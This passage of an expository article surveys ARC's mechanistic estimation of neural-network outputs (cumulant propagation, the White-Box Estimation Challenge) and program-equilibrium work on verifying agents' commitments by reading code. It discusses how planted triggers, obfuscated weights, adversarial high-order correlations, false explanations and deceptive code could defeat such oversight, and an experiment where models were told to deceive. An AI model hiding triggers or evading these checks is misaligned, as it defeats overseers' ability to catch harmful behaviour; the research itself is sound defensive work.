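Finally, the estimator has to be mechanistic, a word that ARC hasn't defined formally. Suppose a network's known structure gives no reason to predict an average output other than 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at $100/2^n$, because the 100 results give no structural reason to change the estimate for the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, this answer is badly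 wrong. ARC's position is that there would then be a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and that the estimator needs that explanation.

The conjecture assumes that a large deviation from a simple estimate must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have an average output of 0.49 when the simple estimate is 0.5. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that identifies those ten bits, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and calculate the exact average.

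In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give the intuition that blindly checking things should never beat deliberately choosing what to check. They call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that one could estimate how often a chess-playing network would beat another without playing any games between them.

The general conjecture is also hard to refute. If a method does worse than sampling on some network, the right explanation may exist but nobody has found it, and people can disagree about which methods count as mechanistic. Claims about a particular kind of network are much easier to test, and ARC has concentrated on those.

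### How cumulant propagation works

The most developed mechanistic method is cumulant propagation, which summarizes all the inputs with statistics called cumulants and passes these through the network instead of individual inputs. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe lopsidedness, heavy tails and relations among three or more neurons that don't show up in pairs. These higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so an estimator that tracks only the first two orders treats the activations as jointly normal.

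For means and covariances, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with the input distribution. Wu and colleagues use independent standard normal inputs, so each mean is 0, each variance is 1 and each covariance is 0.
2. At each weight matrix $W$, replace the means $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, compute every neuron's new mean and variance as if its input were normally distributed. Multiply the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ by $c_i c_j$, where $c_i$ is the average slope of the activation function at neuron $i$. For a ReLU, $c_i$ is the probability that the neuron is on.
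4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, and read off the mean of the output.

A network with two inputs is enough to see the steps at work. Its first layer computes

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$$

Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Each neuron is on half the time, so their estimated covariance is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. (The exact value is 0.18.)

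The network then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0 and an estimated variance of $0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.382$, so its standard deviation is 0.618. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 averages 0.399 times the standard deviation, which gives an estimate of 0.246.

| What the estimator tracks | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Means and the average variance | 0.329 |
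| Means and all covariances | 0.246 |
| (True value) | 0.178 |

Tracking the covariance removes about half of the error, but the estimate is still 38 percent too high. Most of the remaining error comes from treating $h_1 - h_2$ as normally distributed, when it is exactly zero on the 35 percent of inputs where both neurons are off.

The method works much better on wide networks, because each neuron's sum of hundreds of weakly related terms is close to normally distributed. An estimator can also account for the remaining deviations from normality by tracking cumulants up to a higher order $K$. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of random networks of fixed depth, the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer.

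Covariance propagation multiplies $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about as much computation as $n$ forward passes. With the same computation, sampling has a mean squared error proportional to $1/n$, while covariance propagation has one proportional to $1/n^2$.

Memory and computation grow quickly with the order of the cumulants. At a width of 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues store the highest-order table in factored form, which reduces the computation by a factor of about $n$ without changing the result.

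Wu and colleagues also found a flaw in the obvious version of the algorithm when they analysed its error. The approximation in step 3 loses little accuracy for covariances between different neurons, because these are small in a wide random network. But a neuron's variance isn't small, so the algorithm has to compute it separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

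### Theorem and measurements for random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \Theta\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ for sampling}$$

The theorem assumes a fixed number of hidden layers, a growing width $n$, and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, as in an untrained network. The error is an average over such networks, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any single network. It also applies only when the required accuracy is high, with $\varepsilon^2$ at most of order $1/n^2$ but not shrinking faster than every power of $1/n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't one, but the paper predicts that the result extends to it.

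A theorem about growing width doesn't give the width a network needs in practice, so the researchers also measured the error on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. They estimated the true averages from 17 billion samples per network. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants, the highest order tested, did worse than sampling.

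The estimate is less accurate for deeper networks because each layer's approximation feeds into the next. The paper conjectures that the error grows like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, and its measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the fourth-order method's error by 16, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

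These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

### Rare events

Estimating from the weights instead of sampling can help an overseer most when the event is rare. Suppose the event has probability $1/(100N)$ and the overseer draws $N$ samples. The sampling estimate will almost always be zero, and otherwise it will be at least 100 times too high. Its root-mean-square error is about ten times the true probability, whereas always guessing zero gives an error equal to the true probability.

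Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing the last ReLU layer with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. Their networks had a width of 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold. Third-order cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 percent for probabilities of around two in a million, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. It beat every alternative they tried, including guessing zero, down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

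ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on examples, so it doesn't account for a disaster that never occurs in those examples. The formulas in cumulant propagation are differentiable, so training could directly reduce the estimated probability of the disaster. ARC also says that good estimates for the largest models should make it possible to catch a model that behaves well on every training input but would misbehave on other inputs.

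The only network trained this way so far is a toy of width 8, which learned to imitate a random network of width 16. It learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The rare events measured were also an easy case, because they lie in the smooth tail of a nearly normal distribution, whereas a hidden trigger in the memo field would set off a behaviour abruptly.

### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

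Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC's *AlgZoo* shows that this becomes a problem even in small networks. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks trained to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a few neurons after each.

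The 10-parameter network has two neurons and reads only two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it has to point to the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the first number, its neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. When it reads the second number, it subtracts the first neuron from the second and adds $x_1$, and does the reverse for the other neuron. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0) = x_0$, the neurons now hold

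$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

The score for position 0 is $x_1 - x_0$ and the score for position 1 is $x_0 - x_1$, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. These coefficients take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, along the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line therefore misses the diagonal by an angle of about 1/4,096 radians in each of the two regions. The inputs are normally distributed, so all directions are equally likely, and the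 share of inputs on the wrong side is

$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate. It took a handful of operations to compute, while getting the same answer by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

ARC's second, stricter test measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits of surprise, the comparisons in four regions for 4 bits, and the near-equality in the other two for about 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training had to supply, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

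Going through the regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC had to use approximate symmetries in the network's weights to roughly match the efficiency of sampling, and thinks it more or less understands the network.

The researchers could not find a good way to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input, from its weights. They worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. For instance, one holds the largest number before the most recent one, and another helps to track the largest number when a particular position is left out. They used the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. But most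 of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the small errors in the account of the first five add up. ARC says it would regard matching sampling on this network as a major research breakthrough, and has posed it as an open challenge.

Anyone can quickly measure this network's accuracy by running it. It is only hard to get that number from the weights. Language models have billions of weights and can perform these tasks as a tiny part of what they do.

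### The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on ARC's methods for random networks. Participants submitted programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. A program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, and shares below a set minimum count as that minimum. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

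Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The budget of $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ operations was enough for about 65,000 forward passes. At this depth, the best-performing methods were mostly variations of sampling, as the organisers acknowledge in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

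According to a participant who writes as jamesrahenry, one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula-based method with the true value, which requires already knowing the answers. Even this version would have come about fifth on the public leaderboard. His survey of the published methods, *A technique census of Phase 1*, includes another team's measurements of ARC's own third-order method. Tracking the third order improved the estimate 46-fold at a depth of 4, but only 1.3-fold at a depth of 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

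The successful sampling methods were selective about what they checked, though. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without added constants doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling, and several teams replaced random directions with 66,048 carefully spaced ones. Another team used a quick statistical pass to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and focused its samples on the uncertain ones. These programs aren't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because they still run the network on examples, but their selectivity fits the intuition behind the conjecture.

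In a reply in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, jamesrahenry compared a formula-based estimator with sampling on networks of many shapes, giving both methods the same amount of computation. The table shows the estimator's error divided by sampling's error, so a value below 1 means the estimator was more accurate.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
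|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The shape used in Phase 1 is almost exactly at the break-even point. Sampling then has the advantage of being able to use the rest of the budget, while more computation doesn't reduce the formulas' error below a certain level.

For Phase 2, which closed on October 17, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. The budget again allowed about 65,000 forward passes. 504aldo, a one-person team ranked around tenth in September, published its program and measurements in *Everything we tried*. Covariance propagation alone had a mean squared error of $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Adding third-order cumulants reduced this to $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$, and a rough approximation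 of the fourth order halved that. The final score was about 200 times better than pure sampling's.

The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. Getting 504aldo's version down to a quarter of the budget took a lot of engineering. Claude wrote all of the code under the participant's direction. A few of the program's constants come from fitting it to eight of the public networks. The leading entries were even more accurate and used less computation, but 504aldo couldn't reconstruct their methods.

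All these rankings come from public leaderboards, and the organisers award the prizes after running the programs on new networks. This caution is justified because two entries at the top of Phase 1 scored about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain, and the organisers removed them.

The results fit the theory well. Formulas have the advantage when networks are wide and shallow, and lose it as depth grows. In Phase 1, many motivated people with capable AI assistants failed to find a good mechanistic estimator for that network shape. This doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, which is only that one exists. The participants also had the easiest kind of network to work with, since random weights contain no learned structure and nobody chose them to mislead.

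### Where the explanation comes from

To apply the matching sampling principle to a trained network, an overseer needs the explanation $\pi$, but the basic version of the principle is only a claim that $\pi$ exists. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", in which a separate algorithm follows the training process and builds $\pi$ step by step, in about the same time as training takes. This would roughly double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

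For this to work, the developer would have to build the explanation during training or keep a complete record of training. If an auditor receives only the finished weights, the principle does not guarantee that the auditor can find $\pi$ in a reasonable time, and finding it may be infeasible if someone has obfuscated the network.

The auditor would also have to trust the explanation, $\pi$. In proof-carrying code, a checker rejects a false proof, but ARC's estimator may accept $\pi$ without checking it. ARC defends this with the example of a training process that tries many random sets of weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An algorithm that tracked the search could state in $\pi$ that this output is unusual, but it would have no short proof. ARC adds that its accuracy guarantee would hold on average over the randomness in training, whether or not anyone can check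 the explanation.

That is a good answer when the developer runs the explaining algorithm honestly, but it doesn't help if the developer writes a false explanation to get a dangerous agent approved. ARC suggests that a version with checkable explanations might exist if the estimator could run longer, by a factor equal to the number of weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, the estimator would run about 100 billion times as long, which ARC doubts is feasible.

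### Errors without warning

Cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but training or an adversary can make them large. Suppose each invoice has three yes-or-no features, each true half the time, and the number of true features is always odd. Any two features are independent, so all the covariances between them are zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances therefore treats all three features as independent and estimates that all three are true on 1/8 of invoices, when the correct share is 1/4. It also estimates that all three are false on 1/8 of invoices, when the correct share is zero.

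A third-order cumulant would reveal this relation, but for any fixed order, someone can use more features to build a relation that appears only at the next order. If the agent overpays exactly when all the features are true, the estimate of how often it overpays will be wrong, and nothing in the calculation will show the error.

ARC acknowledges that its current method depends on random weights. Its plan for trained networks resembles a proof by induction: it would start with a random network and, at each training step, update some advice about which high-order cumulants have become important. Another idea is to describe trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. In 2025, it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues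 list trained networks and adversarially chosen ones as open problems, both of which they think probably require access to the process that produced the weights.

One advantage of sampling is that someone who draws 10,000 random invoices can calculate a margin of error that holds for any agent, however strange its weights, as long as it behaves the same way in tests as in use. No comparable margin exists for a mechanistic estimate of a trained network, so the estimate can be biased without anyone noticing. In the contest, two teams independently found that multiplying the formulas' answer by about 0.992 cut the error to roughly a third, but nobody could derive that number from theory. The teams noticed the bias only because they had reference answers from enormous numbers of samples.

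An auditor can check a mechanistic estimate against sampling when the event is common. If the event has a one-in-a-trillion chance, sampling is very unlikely to produce it, so there is nothing to compare the estimate with. If the estimate matches sampling on more frequent events, such as slightly excessive payments, that is some evidence that it is right about the rare event too, but a planted trigger could cause the rare event without affecting the more frequent ones.

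Even a correct estimate is an average over some distribution of inputs. Wu and colleagues' method needs a distribution they can write down, and they leave real data, where one has only examples, as an open problem. ARC proposes attaching a generative model, a network that turns random noise into realistic inputs, to the network being studied and analysing the two as one. The auditor would then learn how often the agent overpays on the invoices the generative model produces.

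An agent that overpays on only one invoice in a trillion on average might still overpay every time for a supplier who knows what triggers the error. ARC proposes searching for the input distribution with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe and training the model to behave well there too. The search has to cover inputs that nobody can produce. ARC's example is a model that behaves harmfully when given the factors of a certain 2,048-bit number, which nobody knows how to factor. No test could include that input, so an estimate from the weights would have to account for it.

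## Verifying another agent's commitment by reading its code

The overseer can also be another agent. Suppose a company's purchasing agent agrees to pay for goods at the same moment that a supplier's sales agent ships them, and no court can enforce the deal. Each side wants the other agent's promise to be a commitment fixed in its code. If the agents can read each other's code, each can try to check the other's promise before acting.

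The standard model of such a deal is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates (pays or ships) or defects (keeps the money or the goods). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the company's first:

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Company defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

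Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who can't see each other's plans therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but some pairs that cooperate are too.

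### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. It is safe because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which also cooperates. If both owners submit it, each gets 2. If one owner switches to any other program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1.

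CliqueBot is also brittle. The two programs defect against each other if one owner adds a comment to the code, or if one program is in C++ and the other in Python. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but people would have to work out beforehand which programs deserve to be on it. CliqueBot itself only compares texts, so it predicts nothing about unfamiliar code.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

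FairBot instead checks what the opponent does. It searches all texts of up to $k$ characters for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. There is a short proof of cooperation if the opponent always cooperates, but none if it always defects.

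Two FairBots cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough, though this result is less obvious. Each can cooperate only after proving that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95 percent predicted that both searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect.

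The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box X$ for the statement "the system can prove $X$". The theorem says that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box X \to X, \text{ then it proves } X$$

A system can prove $\Box X \to X$ only for statements $X$ that it can already prove, even though one would expect everything provable to be true. If $X$ is "1 = 2", for instance, then $\Box X \to X$ means that the system never proves 1 = 2. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 1 = 2, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result.

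The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\Psi$, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "If $\Psi$ is provable, then $X$." The proof assumes that the system proves $\Box X \to X$.

1. Suppose $\Psi$ is provable. Then the system proves "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $X$", because that is what $\Psi$ says.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that $\Psi$ is provable.
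3. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of $X$. By the assumption, $X$ is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if $\Psi$ is provable, then $X$. The system can carry out this argument itself, and its conclusion is $\Psi$, so the system has proved $\Psi$.
5. Since $\Psi$ is provable, $X$ follows.

Suppose two different people each write a FairBot. We ignore the length limit for now. Let $A$ mean "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and $B$ mean "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

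1. From the code, the system can prove $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$.
3. The system can therefore prove that if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then both $A$ and $B$ are true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "$A$ and $B$". Each FairBot's search finds a proof, and both cooperate.

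The argument does not depend on the programs being alike. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can also search for proofs in different formal systems, within limits. Self-reference makes prediction fail when an agent does the opposite of the prediction, but here it helps, because a proof that the FairBots will cooperate makes them cooperate.

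### What the length limit changes

Without a limit on proof length, FairBot would search forever whenever no proof exists. A limit ensures that it reaches a decision, but a low one can prevent it from proving something true. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with FairBot's counterpart, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. It finds the proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages.

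Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots with proof-length limit $k$ always cooperate with each other when $k$ is above a certain threshold. The proof they need has to mention $k$, but writing down a number takes few characters, so the proof grows much more slowly than $k$ and fits within the limit once $k$ is large enough.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem even for a single specified proof system. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved in Lean that the threshold exists for a concrete system, but their method doesn't give its value. The delicate part is the second step in the proof of Löb's theorem, where the system proves that a proof exists. Critch assumed that a short proof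 would suffice for this step. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the required length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is slow enough for the argument to hold.

Searching for a proof by checking texts in alphabetical order would take far too long in practice, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the order doesn't affect the result, and Critch and colleagues point out that programs that try the known proof of mutual cooperation first finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could also send the proof along with its code, as in proof-carrying code.

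The table shows what happens when the limits are equal and large enough.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates |
| **CUPOD** | Both cooperate | Both defect | CUPOD cooperates, FairBot defects | Both defect |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous than FairBot. In this case Löb's theorem produces a proof that both defect. The result for FairBot against CUPOD was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects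 and CUPOD cooperates.

Even experts with the full code make mistakes about programs like these. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They present it as an easy exercise to show that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it instead defects against every opponent, given a large enough limit on its proof search. If the program defects, the statement it tries to prove is automatically true, because the "if" part is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

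### Proofs about some opponents

FairBot doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to classify every program, just as a sound verifier may answer "unknown". It needs proofs about only some opponents and defects against all the others, including programs that would have cooperated. It can also handle an opponent built to do the opposite of whatever anyone proves about it, because it finds no proof and defects.

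Owners therefore have a reason to write code that others can check. Critch and colleagues note that FairBot rewards cooperation only when it can verify it, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled for its proof search. Mutual cooperation also doesn't require certainty. In one variant, each program cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove the other cooperates with probability at least $q$. The probability that both cooperate is then at least $2q-1$, which is 98 percent for $q = 0.99$.

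A program's commitment is harder to verify if it cooperates because its search for a proof fails, rather than because it finds one, as FairBot does. The other side then has to prove that a search through proofs of up to $k$ characters finds nothing, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can't always fit into $k$ characters itself. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings they studied among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long such proofs have to be.

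This affects PrudentBot, a program designed by Barasz and colleagues that looks like an improvement on FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so misses an extra point it could get by defecting. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate when proofs are unlimited, but when proofs are limited, whether they cooperate depends on the same open question. An agent that wants others to trust it would do better to follow the rule "pay if there is proof of delivery" than "pay unless there is something suspicious".

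### Simulation with a random stop

A program could also simulate its opponent to see how the opponent will act. If both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a random stop. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

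When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has probability $\varepsilon$ of being the last. The chance that the chain is longer than $n$ levels is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average chain has 20 levels. The program at the last level cooperates, and every level above copies it, so both players always cooperate.

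An opponent that always defects gets 3 points when the program cooperates blindly and 1 point otherwise, so its average is

$$3\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this is 1.1, well below the 2 points from cooperating. Unlike FairBot, the program can be exploited, but only rarely. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other.

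The method breaks down with three players. Each program now has two others to simulate, and does so with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so each simulation starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this number is above 1, and the simulations tend to multiply faster than they end. Let $p$ be the probability that everything eventually stops. Either the program stops at once, or both simulations it starts have to stop:

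$$p = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \quad \text{for } \varepsilon < \tfrac12$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the programs finish only about 5 percent of the time. An $\varepsilon$ of one half or more would guarantee that they finish, but they would then cooperate blindly at least half the time.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, repair this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If this count, $T$, is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on shortened lists, with between 1 and $T$ numbers removed from the front. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02, then $T = 2$, and the simulated programs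 run on lists with $T = 1$ and $T = 0$. Every simulation has a smaller $T$ than the program that started it, so the simulations nest at most $T$ levels deep and the programs finish with probability 1.

The programs may still take very long to finish. With three players and no reuse of earlier results, the procedure involves $4^T$ program runs, or about 270 billion at $T = 19$, the average for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, simulation can't produce every outcome that programs comparing texts can. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already solved the problem of getting programs to halt with more than two players when players hold private information.

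Simulating an agent means running it, so this is testing rather than prediction from code. Its advantage is that it works as easily on a neural network as on a ten-line program. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, because it has no information about how many steps come after its own. A real language model might detect the simulation from other cues.

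### Language models that read and write strategies

Programs that analyse one another's code have a poor record in open competition. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament gave every program its opponent's source code, but the top finishers did not use the code because program analysis was fragile. A later tournament instead gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

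Language models have made code much easier to read automatically. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the original code, code without comments or meaningful class names, and code with all names scrambled.

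| Model | Original | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The small drop after scrambling suggests that the better models follow the logic and don't just recognise famous strategies by name. But even o4-mini was wrong about one strategy in eight, and it was wrong more often about strategies that use randomness. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The questions were also easy to answer without reading the code, since the researchers got the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds. None of the strategies was written to fool the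 reader.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, the model was given the opponent's previous program and the results so far, and wrote a new program. That program could read the opponent's current code while playing the game. Some players were told only to maximise their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were told to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code.

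The programs used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The model writing them still responded to the code it had read, and from the second meta-round on, a judge model rated only 9.9 percent of the programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. Responding to the previous program works as long as opponents change slowly, but it doesn't verify a commitment, since the opponent can submit different code in the next meta-round. The players instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, populations in the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers took over.

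Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model as an approximate interpreter. The model reads the other player's policy as code, writes a policy in response, and revises it after seeing error messages and scores. With o4-mini, the method found the best outcome almost immediately in three small coordination games. In a task where two agents have to meet to collect food, the results were unstable and got worse in later steps. The players shared the same goal in every test, so neither had a reason to hide a trick in its code. An approximate reading also doesn't prove what the code will do, so a purchasing agent that relied on one could be misled by a supplier who wrote deceptive code.

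### Transparency and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. For eight short programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, they proved how every pair plays except two, which depend on the open question about failed searches. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code. The researchers then gave each program a noisy signal about its opponent, consisting of a probability for each of the eight programs. One kind of signal makes it hard to distinguish programs that behave alike, and another makes it hard to distinguish programs with similar code.

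They varied the transparency level and the caution level. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. A program cooperates only if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with is at least the caution level. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread.

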